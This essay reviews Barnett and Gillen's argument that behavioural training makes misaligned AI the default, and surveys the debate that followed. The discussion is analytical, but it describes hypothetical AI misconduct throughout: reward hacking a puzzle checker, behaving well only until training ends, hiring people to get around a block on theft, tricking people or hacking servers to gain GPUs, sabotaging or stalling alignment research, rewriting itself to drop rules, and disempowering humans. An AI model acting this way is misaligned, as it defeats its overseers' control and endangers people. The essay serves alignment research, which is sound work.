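# Responses to Barnett and Gillen's argument that misalignment is the default outcome

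## What Barnett and Gillen argued, and where people replied

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its makers intended. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about how likely training is to produce such systems as AI grows more capable. On 26 January 2024, Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen published a long post titled *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where these researchers publish and debate. They argue that if developers use current methods to build an AI that can do hard, novel science, it will pursue goals that nobody intended, and the result will be catastrophic for people.

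Gillen's alignment research is mostly "vaguely agent foundations", the mathematical theory of what agents and goals are. He used to be on a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. Barnett and Gillen say near the beginning of the post that the views in it are their own, not those of MIRI or other researchers there. They are fairly confident of most of their individual claims, but they think it likely that some sections contain mistakes, and plausible that those mistakes would change the conclusion dramatically.

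### The six premises

Without its examples and appendices, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers will build AI that can do hard tasks, such as curing cancer, and people will try to use it for them.
2. An AI that can do hard tasks must be approximately consequentialist, which is to say that its behavior is well described as choosing actions to bring about an outcome.
3. Such an AI must learn new facts and skills as it works, and must largely direct that learning itself.
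4. Behavioral training, the way developers now make AI, leaves the goals of such an AI underspecified, so that it will by default pursue unintended ones.
5. If the AI is misaligned, people cannot safely extract the useful work from it.
6. An AI that capably pursues unintended goals would be catastrophic for people.

Premise 1 is an assumption, and most of its content is in the definition of "hard". Barnett and Gillen call a task hard if it has three properties. Its search space is enormous, and only a tiny share of the possible sequences of actions succeeds. It involves many obstacles that are new to the AI and different from one another. It is also outcome-oriented, meaning that people can say what success would be but cannot write down the steps. For example, baking a cake is outcome-oriented if the baker is told only "bake a cake" and has to work out how, but not if the baker follows a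 recipe line by line. Curing cancer is outcome-oriented on a vast scale, because a doctor can describe a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed, but nobody can list the experiments that lead to it. Barnett and Gillen's main example of a hard task is the Manhattan Project, and they also cite the Apollo program and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They define "powerful AI" as a program that can do hard tasks autonomously. Much useful work, such as writing fairly simple code, is not hard in this sense, and they accept that an AI could do it and be safe.

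Barnett and Gillen argue that an AI that can do such tasks would pursue outcomes because of the obstacles it has to overcome. A system that relied on ready-made responses would need one for everything that could go wrong in a research project, and no training process can cover all of those beforehand. It takes far less computation to store the desired outcome and work out a way around each obstacle when it comes up. Only a system that does this could cope with an entirely new class of obstacle. They also argue by induction that an AI that has overcome a hundred varied obstacles on the way to a goal will probably overcome the next one of similar difficulty. They rely heavily on this step later, because they count security measures as obstacles.

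They also give a formal test for an outcome goal. Let *a* stand for the AI's early actions, *s* for a short stretch of later states of the world (only the facts that matter to the goal), and *g* for the AI's internal representation of the goal. The goal is consequentialist if

MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε,

where ε is some small number. MI is mutual information, which measures how much an observer's uncertainty about one thing shrinks on learning another, and the bar means "given". So once the observer knows the future state, the actions tell the observer almost nothing more about the goal. If the goal is a good cake on the table by six o'clock, a look at the table at six settles the matter, and it makes no difference whether the baker melted the butter first.

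A constraint, by contrast, is a goal about near-term actions, such as "do not lie" or "follow this recipe", and it has the reverse property. Given the AI's actions *a* and the states of the world while it is acting, *s′*, the outcome *s* adds almost no information about the constraint *c*, so MI(*s*; *c* | *a*, *s′*) ≤ ε. For example, someone who has watched a baker work already knows whether the baker followed the recipe, and seeing the finished cake adds nothing.

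Taken literally, the first formula is about what the goal is, but Barnett and Gillen explain it as being about whether the AI achieved the goal. Their explanation is the safer reading. When an agent tries and fails, its actions reveal its aim much better than the final state does, so the literal version would exclude many agents that are plainly pursuing outcomes. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on which reading is used.

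Premise 3 is that no AI can begin a project of this size with all the knowledge it needs. Manhattan Project scientists, for example, had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do difficult calculations. A human supervisor could in principle decide what the AI learns next, but the supervisor would have to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's abilities, and research would go little faster than it does now. If the supervisor approves whatever the AI asks to learn, the AI is effectively directing its own learning.

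The post's central premise is about training. Behavioral training covers any method that runs a model, gives feedback on its outputs and adjusts the model accordingly. Examples include reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior, and training a model to predict the next token (roughly, the next word) of a text. Such feedback affects the AI's goal only through its behavior, and many different goals would produce the same behavior in training, which is what underspecification means. Barnett and Gillen list ways this could happen. Suppose developers train an AI to solve puzzles, the program that checks the solutions has a flaw, and they penalize the AI whenever it exploits the flaw. Training might give the AI something like a rule against cheating, but it might just as well give it a false belief that cheating does not work, and nobody could tell the two apart during training.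 If the AI has the false belief and can learn for itself, it may later discover that cheating does work and start doing it.

Another of their cases involves what they call an outer-shell constraint, a learned block on certain actions that is separate from the AI's goal. Developers train an AI to make money legally and punish it for stealing from bank accounts. The AI may acquire the plain goal of making money, plus a circuit that rejects actions resembling theft. On a later task it could treat that circuit as an obstacle and hire people to do the stealing. Barnett and Gillen compare this with a fear of heights, which people do not count among their values and will try to overcome when it gets badly in the way. Their list also includes goals that shift when the AI misreads a stray piece of text as an instruction, and means that turn into ends, as when an AI that runs a factory comes to value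 power over the employees for its own sake. It also covers rewards that favor flattering the overseer, and deliberate deception by an AI that behaves well only until training ends.

Premise 5 addresses a plan that several AI companies held in 2024 to use early powerful AI to speed up alignment research, even if nobody could be sure of the AI's goals. Barnett and Gillen argue that a misaligned AI could escape, sabotage the work or merely stall, and that people who do not fully understand the research would struggle to notice. In an appendix, they consider an assistant that does four hours' worth of human work at a time and is supposed to make a researcher thirty times as productive. A researcher who works twelve hours a day would need 360 hours of work from the assistant daily, or ninety tasks, which leaves eight minutes to read each result and set the next task. Wiping the assistant's memory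 between tasks might make it safer, but the assistant would then spend each task catching up. If it keeps its memory, it can plan over much longer than four hours, which removes the reason for thinking it safe.

The last premise rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and power help with almost any large goal. People also want resources and power, and they can switch the AI off, so an AI with unintended goals would have strong reasons to disempower them. Barnett and Gillen doubt that the AI's goals would be modest enough to be satisfied once and for all, because developers would be asking for something on the scale of a cure for cancer and have no fine control over how ambitious each part of the resulting goal is.

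### What the argument does not claim

Barnett and Gillen say their argument does not depend on superintelligence. The AI only has to be capable enough for hard tasks, and it need not optimize perfectly. They use the word "approximate" because goal-directedness comes in degrees, just as a walking robot may recover from a gentle poke but fail to get up after a hard shove. They allow for constraints on the AI's behavior, and they do not describe its inner workings, which they expect to be a mess, as in humans and other products of evolution. They did not regard the systems of 2024 as dangerous. They thought GPT-4 could look consequentialist on tasks close to its training but broke down fairly often on new obstacles.

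Barnett and Gillen argue that misalignment is likely given how developers make AI, not that alignment is impossible in principle. The "fundamental advances" in their title are whatever would make misalignment less likely, and they decline to speculate about what those would be. Their first request to developers is to stop trying to build powerful AI by behavioral training, though they say they do not expect anyone to listen.

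Barnett and Gillen's argument is a chain of conditionals, and they invite readers who reject one step to treat each later section as a separate claim about what would follow if the earlier steps were true. A critic can therefore grant everything about training and still avoid the conclusion by denying that capable systems must pursue outcomes. Each uncertain premise also weakens the argument. For illustration, a reader who gave each of the six premises a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion about a 53% chance.

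Premise 4, by contrast, is itself disjunctive. A single failure of goal specification is enough for misalignment, so each further mechanism on the list makes the premise more probable. Showing that outer-shell constraints are far-fetched, for example, does not rule out false beliefs or flawed rewards. A critic has to give a general reason why training tends to find the intended goal. Premise 3 supports the premises on training and control, because self-directed learning takes the AI into situations that its training did not cover and makes it harder to supervise. Doubts about premise 3 weaken those two premises but do not refute them.

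### The discussion since 2024

The replies mainly challenged three of the premises. Some critics doubted that an AI able to do science needs a single stable goal (premise 2), some found the account of training speculative (premise 4), and some expected to get useful safety research out of AI whatever its goals (premise 5). Premise 6 drew less attention. One commenter thought it assumed a sudden leap from powerlessness to near-omnipotence, but Barnett and Gillen denied this.

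Much of this first appeared in the comments under the post. Barnett was the first to answer a commenter who thought that an AI scientist could be as harmless as a chess program. Gillen suspected that the two were talking past each other and started a second line of discussion with the same commenter. Gillen also answered the most detailed critique, which went through the post section by section, and considered it fairly representative of "the dominant cluster of views currently in the alignment community". After that, Gillen wrote most of the replies.

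Later in 2024 Gillen published a short post about having mistakenly believed that language models, with only a little further training, would make safe and superhumanly useful helpers. Gillen came to think the mistake was reasoning from the models that existed at the time, which had few goals, when the question was about models able to do research. A commenter, Matt, replied that being capable of pursuing goals is different from having one fixed goal in every context. Their exchange grew into a dialogue, *Context-dependent consequentialism*, which they published unfinished because of other commitments. Gillen opened it with two claims they seemed to disagree about: that high capability implies long-term goals that stay the same across contexts, and that goals that vary with context do not survive the AI's own reflection.

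Gillen later reviewed the original post, probably in the winter of 2025–26, since LessWrong's annual review opened to posts from 2024 only at the end of 2025. "I stand by the arguments", Gillen wrote, while regretting that the beliefs behind them had not become much more widespread. Most of Gillen's second thoughts were about presentation. Gillen would now cut at least half the words and move the first three sections, on hard tasks, consequentialism and learning, into a separate post, because they kept readers from reaching the section on training. Gillen also thought the post spent too much effort on persuading people who do not believe that trained AIs have goals. In Gillen's view, most alignment research still overlooked that an advanced AI learns and grows, along a path that depends on details training leaves open.

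After AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one commenter objected that it had been a mistake to single out novel science as the dangerous ability. The commenter wrote that Barnett and Gillen had counted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as science on the scale they meant, and that the AIs behind the new proof had behaved well, as far as anyone could tell.

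## Must a capable system have one stable goal?

Premise 2 rests on the point that an AI cannot store a response to every obstacle in advance, so it has to choose its actions based on a target outcome. Barnett and Gillen give the example of an AI that builds a fusion rocket. The project involves a huge number of engineering problems, and for each one the AI has to propose a design, test whatever is unknown and improve the design. If the AI can solve new problems like these as they arise, its behavior is well described as pursuing the goal of building the rocket.

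An AI could work toward building a rocket on one project and have no interest in rockets on the next. It could also pursue the rocket within limits, though Barnett and Gillen think that simple constraints fail under pressure. For example, an AI that may not say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. A more robust rule against manipulation is easiest to state as an outcome, such as that the listener should not end up with less accurate beliefs. One commenter, who had already raised the point with Gillen, thought there were other options besides outcomes and fixed constraints. A goal might instead refer to a concept that the AI refines as it learns, partly from human feedback, and developers might be able to steer an AI toward such a goal.

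Another commenter compared science to chess. A chess program searches hard for good moves but doesn't resist being switched off, because its search stays inside the game. Developers could likewise train an AI to produce scientific insights and grade them on scientific value alone. Barnett replied that the hard part is keeping the search inside the domain, since even an AI that only wanted to run certain computations might act in the world to get more computing power. The commenter then granted that a fully automated scientist would be dangerous, but thought an AI could still contribute a lot by developing theory and leaving the experiments to people.

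In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This is some evidence for the chess comparison. Barnett and Gillen counted Fermat's Last Theorem among their hard tasks, so they cannot easily dismiss this proof as too small. But mathematics is the part of science most like chess, so the proof is much weaker evidence about an AI that has to run a laboratory.

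### The simulator belief

Gillen once thought that a language model is a simulator, which imitates whoever might have written a text and has no aims of its own. On this view, the danger would come from reinforcement learning, so developers who used only a little further training could have superhumanly useful helpers that were still safe. Premise 2 would then hardly have mattered. Gillen presented this view publicly to people learning about alignment.

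Gillen dropped this view after deciding that it treated models capable of research as if they were like the language models of the time. Those language models had no misaligned goals because they had no goals at all, but a model that does research needs some understanding of why certain actions produce certain results.

Gillen had also judged how dangerous an AI was by how much reinforcement learning was used to train it. Such training does encourage goal-directed behavior, but anyone who assumes that an AI can do research has already assumed that it is goal-directed, whatever made it so. Gillen still thinks that a simulation accurate enough to reproduce a person's way of thinking would be safe, in the sense that it would have that person's goals. But nobody is building one, and Gillen expects that doing so would mean giving up a great deal of competence.

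Some commenters disagreed about whether language models had ever been simulators. One gave the example of a hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a text but hard to turn back into it. If the training data contains weak hashes followed by the original texts, a model will probably learn to unscramble them, although the people who produced the data never did. Another commenter expected the model to fall back on imitation if the hash were strong, proposed varying the strength to measure how far a model simulates, and asked how anyone could be confident without such experiments. Gillen's correction doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns models that can already do research.

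### Fixed goals and context-dependent goals

Matt MacDermott, in a reply that Gillen quotes at the start of the later dialogue, distinguished two meanings of "goal-directed". A system may have a fixed goal that it pursues capably in every context, or it may be able to pursue goals capably, with the context determining which goal it pursues, if any. MacDermott thought that high capability implies only the second, and that a fixed goal is much more obviously dangerous.

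Gillen partly agreed, but thought context-dependent goals were unstable. For example, someone who pursues ice cream whenever they see it will do worse at everything else, notice this and try to stop. Someone who ignores free money on Tuesdays, because they don't care about money that day, will be annoyed on Wednesday and try to do better the next week. Gillen argued that competent research requires some long-term goals, which give a system a reason to merge or remove its context-dependent ones. He did not know how strong this pressure would be, or how hard the inconsistencies would be to remove.

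Both examples involve a person who already has reason to see the lapse as a mistake. The person in the Tuesday example cares about money on the other six days, remembers Tuesday and can plan for the next one. A model that starts every task with no memory of the last one can't remember an earlier lapse or use it to plan for the next. The examples fit an AI that works on one project for months, keeps what it learns and directs its own learning, so Gillen's reply depends heavily on premise 3.

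Gillen also thought the distinction mattered less for safety than it seemed to, because a fixed goal is more dangerous only in that it makes a system better at carrying out long plans, and an AI that can do research is already assumed to be good at those. Another commenter added that if an AI puts superhuman effort into a goal incompatible with human survival, it does not matter what it would have wanted in another context.

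The reply was that great skill at research may require the ability to pursue a goal, but not the habit of "monomaniacally optimising the universe" toward one. The commenter did not accept that an AI could have the ability without the habit, and argued that nobody could use an AI to align AI much smarter than people unless it was very good at steering the world.

The other participant replied that some amount of effort is surely neither useless nor world-ending. The commenter agreed that roughly human-level AI would qualify, but asked how a company could make sure that its next training run stopped there. The other participant knew of no way, and conceded that a widely deployed model would probably end up using its abilities almost to the full. It still seemed possible to them, in principle, to build a mind that wants to help and deliberately holds back. The objection therefore still holds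 as a claim that such a mind could exist, but leaves open whether training would produce one.

### The dialogue and where it stopped

In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Gillen and MacDermott discuss an AI that can carry out a six-month machine learning research project. They agree that it must set objectives, plan toward them and revise its plans. MacDermott asks whether it could do all this with the resources it was given and see no reason to hack into a server for more GPUs (the chips used for such research), even if it were able to.

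Gillen first took this to mean an AI with a ban on certain strategies. Gillen thought such an AI could exist and be stable, but that instilling the ban would be about as hard as instilling the right goal. MacDermott instead meant that an AI trained on human work might learn to combine humanlike tactics in new ways, and if seizing GPUs was not among those tactics, it wouldn't come up with it. The AI might also plan in some areas and not in others, choosing chess moves by looking ahead but jokes by repeating ones from its training. It could even have the knowledge to take over GPUs without ever using it in its plans.

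Gillen thought research would break down this separation. Researchers constantly notice that they lack some knowledge, get it, and plan with it. An AI able to do research would have practiced this in thousands of different contexts. It would be strange if it worked to answer unsolved scientific questions but not to fix a shortage of chips, and an AI that had learned the skill so narrowly would not be much use on new problems.

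MacDermott and Gillen were also picturing different machines. MacDermott imagined existing models improving step by step, mostly by storing more and more useful computation. Gillen began with planning that still works when completely new obstacles appear, which language models seemed mostly to lack. For instance, when given an easy version of a well-known riddle, they tended to complete the familiar pattern. Gillen allowed that a model might plan better by writing out its reasoning, as OpenAI's o1 did, but people would then have to predict how the reasoning generalizes, and their knowledge of the underlying model would be a poor guide. Since then Claude, a language model, has proved the Riemann hypothesis, with Alpöge guiding the approach until near the end. MacDermott was right to take improvements in such models seriously as a route to research ability, though this doesn't show which algorithms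 the models run internally.

MacDermott suggested that the crux was whether a language model needs more consequentialist algorithms inside it to become competent at pursuing outcomes, or just needs to execute the ones it has better. A chess program that has learned to judge positions very well plays far better than one that judges them by a few hand-written rules, although both search through moves in the same way. Gillen thought the answer was obvious, because any process that stays on course for an outcome despite new obstacles is a consequentialist algorithm.

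Gillen considered the GPU example the crux. The AI would have to realize that it needs more computing power, find a server that has some, and try to get in by looking for passwords, asking people or tricking them, switching methods if one failed. Gillen claimed that any genuinely novel six-month project has more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than this example does. MacDermott had no refutation, but preferred to ask whether the AI would be inclined to act this way, and Gillen agreed that this was the right question.

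That agreement weakens the argument. Distance from the training data is a reasonable guide to whether an AI could come up with the plan, but a poorer guide to whether it would carry it out. Many researchers could work out how to steal a colleague's password, but hardly any of them steal one.

Gillen later went further and said that the conclusion held for almost any inductive bias, meaning a training method's built-in preference for some solutions over others. MacDermott disagreed, arguing that the knowledge a language model can use in planning depends on how a question is asked. For example, a model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not be able to name Pfeiffer's son. Gillen replied that an AI's knowledge might well be patchy in this way, but that the AI could always use its general procedures for finding missing knowledge.

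MacDermott then tried to show that a competent planner could have arbitrary quirks that were not goals. Suppose developers train a model to output only "blah" whenever "blah" is in the prompt. MacDermott was more than 80% confident that the model would usually learn a shortcut that bypassed its planning, rather than search for ways to say "blah". Gillen first suggested that the model might equally say the word because it found it beautiful or feared punishment for leaving it out, but later agreed with MacDermott about this simple case.

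In a harder case, developers forbid the letter "g" in the model's written reasoning. MacDermott expected the model to drift away from techniques with names like "graph aggregation". Gillen thought this was likely for problems with many solutions, but not for problems whose only solution was full of "g"s.

The last case was a model trained to favor the research style of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. MacDermott thought the training would change which strategies occurred to the model, but not its goal. Gillen thought nobody could know this, because the training might instead change the model's preferences, give it a compulsion or bias its memory, and each of these would generalize differently.

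By this point they agreed that much besides goals affects what a capable system does, but disagreed about whether those other influences last. Gillen imagined the Schmidhuber-like AI noticing, after six months, that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas. It would then practice having them, and its style would fade. If the style were part of its goal, the AI would keep it even if its research suffered somewhat.

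The dialogue ended before they had properly discussed reflection, although one of their two starting claims was that context-dependent goals do not survive it. Gillen added a guess at MacDermott's position, while calling it probably incorrect. In that guess, an AI might absorb an unwillingness to take extra computing power so deeply that it overrides planning, and developers might train the AI not to reflect, with a small loss of ability.

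### When a system steps back

Gillen often used human researchers as a guide to what an AI researcher would be like. Thomas Kwa, who had given feedback on the original post, argued in reply to one of Gillen's comments that humans are more agentic than novel science requires. They have biological drives and goals unrelated to science, often want to use any means that work, and can and do stop people from interrupting them. An AI could perhaps do the science without any of these traits. Kwa did not expect limits on agency to be enough unless the problem was easy, but he hoped that operating slightly superhuman agents safely would teach people something about stronger ones.

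James Lucassen proposed a different limit. People break a large goal into smaller ones, and when a small one fails, they step back to the goal above it. He suggested letting an AI step back when its work requires it, but not so far that it questions its basic goals.

Gillen objected that an AI whose attempts keep failing would have good reason to question its goals all the way up the hierarchy. Lucassen meant to answer that even total failure need not lead that far, using failures in Lucassen's own alignment research as an example. But Lucassen realized that those failures had raised the question of whether to do alignment research at all, besides forcing Lucassen to abandon large parts of a plan. A goal comes into question when it turns out to be a bad way of serving the goal above it, which can happen because it is too difficult.

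Gillen thought this made it pointless to train AIs not to reflect, at least for large-scale thinking, while Lucassen thought it only made the training harder. Let MTTR(*n*) be the average time an AI takes to realize that it has made a mistake *n* levels up. Developers usually want this to be short for every *n*. Lucassen suggested using artificial examples with deliberate mistakes to train AIs to have a short MTTR only for small *n*, and treating quick detection at large *n* as a dangerous ability. Such an AI would sometimes get stuck on a mistake made long ago, and people would have to restart it. Lucassen accepted that the plan fails if a stuck AI puts more and more effort into getting unstuck.

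In a similar exchange after the dialogue, a commenter, apparently Lucassen, hoped for an AI that was consequentialist enough to be useful but did not look for conflicts among its instructions. The commenter's example was a man who does the Nazis' accounts for forty years and thinks only about accounting. Gillen was unconvinced because hard research, unlike accounting, forces people to rethink failed strategies. Gillen agreed that a block on reflection was possible, but it would have to hold through six months of work on a seemingly impossible problem, even while it obstructed the solution. Gillen did not trust ordinary training to produce a block that robust.

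Neither of them had a test of how high up a research project forces a system to go. Lucassen's own experience suggests it can be very high. But Lucassen had chosen the career and could leave it, and Kwa's point about surplus human agency applies to this experience too.

### Exploitation or forgone gains

Some people also expect a single stable goal because of coherence arguments. On this reasoning, an agent whose choices do not fit one consistent set of preferences will do badly by its own standards, so a capable agent will tend to become consistent. The usual illustration is a money pump. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with and less money.

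The LessWrong discussion *What money pumps exist, if any, for deontologists?* asks whether an agent can be money-pumped if it maximizes overall welfare but has one unbreakable rule, such as never killing anyone with its bare hands. Gillen answered that the agent forgoes profit whenever the most profitable option breaks the rule, and that others could charge it a fee to break the rule on its behalf. Gillen wasn't sure this counted as a money pump, but thought it raised the same concern, because adversaries could easily create situations where the agent pays them and the world is no different.

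The example mostly shows an agent forgoing gains. As others pointed out, an agent that refuses to do something is in the same position as one that cannot do it. Someone who refuses to haul water may pay to have it delivered, and is better off than without the delivery. Similarly, an agent that pays Gillen's fee is better off by its own standards than if nobody had made the offer, though worse off than it would have been without the rule.

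The exception is an adversary who creates a problem in order to sell the agent the solution. The agent is then worse off than if the adversary had never arrived, so it has been exploited. But this looks more like blackmail than a money pump, and people can also blackmail agents that have no rules.

One participant replied that the agent could also refuse to pay others to kill. The participant added that rules have benefits, since people like doing business with someone who never lies. Gillen doubted that anyone could state the wider rule precisely. If it covered only direct payments, the agent would trade with companies that might or might not be killing people. If it covered every death further down the causal chain, others could threaten to cause such deaths.

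In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker defending MIRI's view concedes that immunity to money pumps does not show that a system has a utility function (a single scale on which it ranks outcomes). The system must also never pass up free money. The agent with the rule meets the first condition but fails the second, at least if only money counts. So does someone who ignores free money on Tuesdays. Nobody can money-pump that person, but they end up poorer than necessary. The pressure toward a single goal must therefore come from training that rewards the extra gains or from the system's own desire for them.

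A participant in the money-pump discussion found one real weakness in rules such as a ban on killing. An AI that takes the highest-ranked option the rule permits may rewrite itself to remove the rule, because rewriting itself doesn't kill anyone. This is a danger when the rule is separate from the AI's goal, as with Barnett and Gillen's outer-shell constraints, but much less of one when the AI values keeping the rule.

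### Does anyone expect pure consequentialism?

In "Foom and Doom 2" (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked why Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and others expect pure consequentialism, meaning AI that cares only about future states of the world. Gillen commented that this was a ridiculously strong view to attribute to them. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples of coherence usually take the agent's preferences as an assumption. In one, a man cares only about how many lives he saves, and the argument shows which choices would waste lives. Yudkowsky also says that valuing a comfortable feeling of certainty is not mathematically improper, though perhaps unwise when lives are at stake.

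Byrnes was not persuaded about Yudkowsky but added a caveat to the post and stopped repeating the claim. Byrnes's underlying complaint was that any behavior maximizes some utility function, so calling an AI a utility maximizer does not help predict its behavior unless someone specifies what the function can contain. Byrnes guessed that Yudkowsky would agree if asked but had not applied the point to the rest of the case for AI risk.

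Another commenter thought that Byrnes should have specified a utility function. Without one, it is easy to imagine an AI making whichever trade-off is convenient in each case, and a function with the desired properties might be too complicated for training to find. The same commenter also gave a tighter version of Gillen's instability argument. If an AI uses one utility function in some situations and a second in others, then while it is using the first, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it always uses the first. This requires that the AI can alter itself and that its current goal covers situations beyond the current task, so a goal that is only about finishing today's proof gives it no such reason.

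Gillen and Byrnes turned out to expect the same kind of advanced AI, an impure consequentialist that cares about outcomes and about other things too. Gillen also admitted to having once thought the coherence arguments proved more about AI risk than they do. In Gillen's later account, people first narrow down an AI's possible goals from the tasks it is useful for and the range of obstacles it can overcome. Coherence arguments justify describing the AI in terms of utility and probability only after that step. On this account, they cannot support premise 2 if the argument from obstacles fails.

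## Does training leave the goal open?

Premise 4 is that if an AI able to do hard research pursues outcomes, behavioral training gives its developers little control over which outcomes it pursues.

### Good behavior, wrong reasons

The same action can follow from different combinations of beliefs and preferences, as the puzzle solver with a false belief shows. Suppose an AI wants its solution to pass the check. It thinks that honest work passes with probability *q* and that hacking the checker works with probability *p*, and it dislikes hacking by an amount *v*. It hacks when *p* − *v* > *q*. Say that honest work passes 60% of the time and hacking works 90% of the time. An AI that knows both probabilities and has *v* = 0.5 refrains, because 0.9 − 0.5 is less than 0.6. An AI that doesn't mind hacking but wrongly puts *p* at 0.2 also refrains. Punishing hacks could have produced either AI,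 and they behave the same in training, but the second will hack once it discovers that *p* is 0.9.

The belief can even be true during training. An AI that expects overseers to punish cheating is right while they are watching and becomes wrong when they stop.

Problems with an outer-shell constraint come from conflict between the constraint and the goal. Besides the money-making AI with a separate block on theft, Barnett and Gillen describe a chess program that searches ahead, guided by a learned estimate of how promising each position is. Its developers have trained that estimate to favor keeping the bishops as far apart as possible. But the program's goal is still to win, so if it searches more deeply than in training, it may find and play a winning line that brings the bishops together. If it also learns as it plays, it may drop the rule altogether because following the rule loses games.

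Goals can also drift. An AI prone to mistaking stray text for an instruction may never do so in training, where tasks are short and contain little else to read. Barnett and Gillen think that an AI whose goals shifted radically would most likely break. It becomes dangerous only if it stays competent, and they assume it does because they are discussing AIs that can finish hard tasks. A commenter on the post added the case of an AI that values warmth, learns that there are only moving particles, and drops the value because nothing in its new picture of the world seems to match it.

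An AI can also come to value a means as an end, as the factory AI does with power. Barnett and Gillen expect the desire for power to be only a small part of the AI's goal, because an AI that pursued power at the factory's expense would do badly in training. If power makes up 1% of the goal, it has little effect while the AI can get only a little power, but it can determine what the AI does once the factory is running as well as it can and a thousand times as much power is within reach.

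### Are these faults speculative?

The commenter who went through the post section by section answered most of this with "shrug, maybe". They weren't confident that any of these problems would arise in practice, and saw no reason to believe that an AI's constraints would divide into inner and outer kinds.

Gillen was surprised, having thought this part of the post was solid for anyone who accepted the earlier premises. Gillen answered that the mechanisms are reasons why feedback on behavior leaves parts of the AI's algorithm unsettled, not forecasts of particular faults. Gillen also thought it odd to call outer-shell constraints speculative when examples are so common. People have habits and addictions they would rather not have, and feel an urge to breathe while trying to hold their breath. A programmer can add a second algorithm to any algorithm to check its output. The commenter promised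 to think more about outer shells, and wondered whether the real objection was to the assumption that the AI is consequentialist.

Gillen's examples show that a mind can have blocks and urges separate from its goals. They are less helpful for judging which prevails when the two conflict. People often overcome a fear of heights, but nobody can hold their breath until they die, because the reflex takes over. Many people never beat an addiction, however hard they try. So an outer-shell constraint could be robust, unless a capable AI is better than people at getting around its own reflexes. It might well be, since it could edit itself or pay someone else to do what it cannot.

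The larger difficulty is that the commenter asked for a reason to expect the faults, and Gillen answered only that training doesn't rule them out. The fact that many goals fit the training behavior doesn't show that the unintended ones are likely, unless we also know something about which goals training favors.

### Counting goals and weighing them

Let *G* be the set of goals that would produce the behavior seen in training, and let *w*(*g*) be the weight that the training method gives to a goal *g*, meaning how strongly it favors that goal over others that fit equally well. The chance of getting the intended goal *g\** is then

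P(*g\** | behavior) = *w*(*g\**) / Σ *w*(*g*), summing over every *g* in *G*.

If *G* contains a thousand goals with equal weights, the chance of getting the intended goal is 0.1%. If the training method favors the intended goal a thousand times as strongly as each of the others, the chance is about 50%. Each new mechanism on Barnett and Gillen's list adds goals to *G*, but the chance depends just as much on the weights *w*.

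Barnett and Gillen say that their post does not focus on inductive bias, which *w* represents. In a footnote, they accept that simpler goals are more likely to be learned correctly, where "simple" means favored by the training method. They also argue that nothing in particular would push an unstable goal toward the intended one as the AI learns. That may be true after training, but during training developers choose the data and rewards to push the goal that way. Barnett and Gillen need to show that this push is usually too weak or misdirected, and the list of mechanisms only partly shows this.

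In the later review, Gillen described this part of the post as a generalization of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's counting argument for scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training to gain power later. Carlsmith argues, roughly, that a great many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while an AI that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, so other things being equal, training is more likely to produce a schemer. Gillen's version relies less on deliberate scheming and more on the "biology-like messiness" of a trained system. This makes it easier to accept, because an AI can have false beliefs or reflexes without understanding anything about its own training.

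But it shares a weakness with Carlsmith's argument. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both, yet neural networks tend to do well on new data of the same kind because training favors some functions over others. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, who co-wrote a rebuttal of the counting argument, expects future AIs to be much more aligned than humans because people "will have dramatically more control over them". Developers can read and change every number in a network. But a commenter under the post, responding to the essay *AI is easy to control*, pointed out that they would also have to know which changes produce the behavior they want. Someone who knew that would more or less have solved interpretability, the problem of working out what goes on inside a network.

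Gillen's better answer to the comparison with ordinary machine learning is that an advanced AI "learns and grows". Tests of generalization usually give a fixed network new data much like the old, but an AI that spends years on cancer research will change as it works. The puzzle solver that doesn't mind hacking would pass every test until it learned the truth about the checker. So the good record of neural networks on new data is only limited reassurance about an AI that directs its own learning. Still, growth doesn't necessarily lead away from the intended goal, since an AI that wants to help people can also learn more about what helps them.

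Gillen now usually frames the argument around the true beliefs that certain tasks require, rather than around goals. This suits the puzzle example, because an AI that needs true beliefs will tend to lose its false ones. Critics can also use this framing, because if the AI already needs accurate beliefs to do well in training, a convenient false belief is less likely to survive until deployment.

### Could developers correct the goal?

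The section-by-section commenter thought developers had a reasonable chance of correcting an AI's goals. They could try many times, perhaps with "okay interpretability tools" that required decent progress but no fundamental advance. If goals change a lot during training, as Barnett and Gillen suggest, that is also a reason to hope developers can change them. Suppose an AI wants to make paperclips but behaves well whenever it thinks people are supervising it. Adversarial training, which looks for situations where a model misbehaves and trains it on them, might broaden the AI's idea of supervision until it behaved well nearly all the time.

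Gillen agreed that training would probably change the goal along with much else, but said the problem was shaping it into a specific goal. In the paperclip case, developers would have to know that they had such an AI, that their changes were affecting its goal, and that the changes were helping. Gillen would already count it as a fundamental advance over standard methods if developers could use interpretability tools to check whether an AI had the intended goal and to guide its training.

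This narrows the thesis to training guided by outputs, so success with interpretability tools would not refute it. But the title calls misalignment the "default" outcome, which is a prediction about what developers will do. If interpretability tools became good enough and every company used them routinely, Barnett and Gillen could be right about behavioral training, but their warning would apply to nobody. The substantive disagreement is about whether ordinary progress will make these tools good enough in time. Whether they count as a fundamental advance is mostly a matter of definition.

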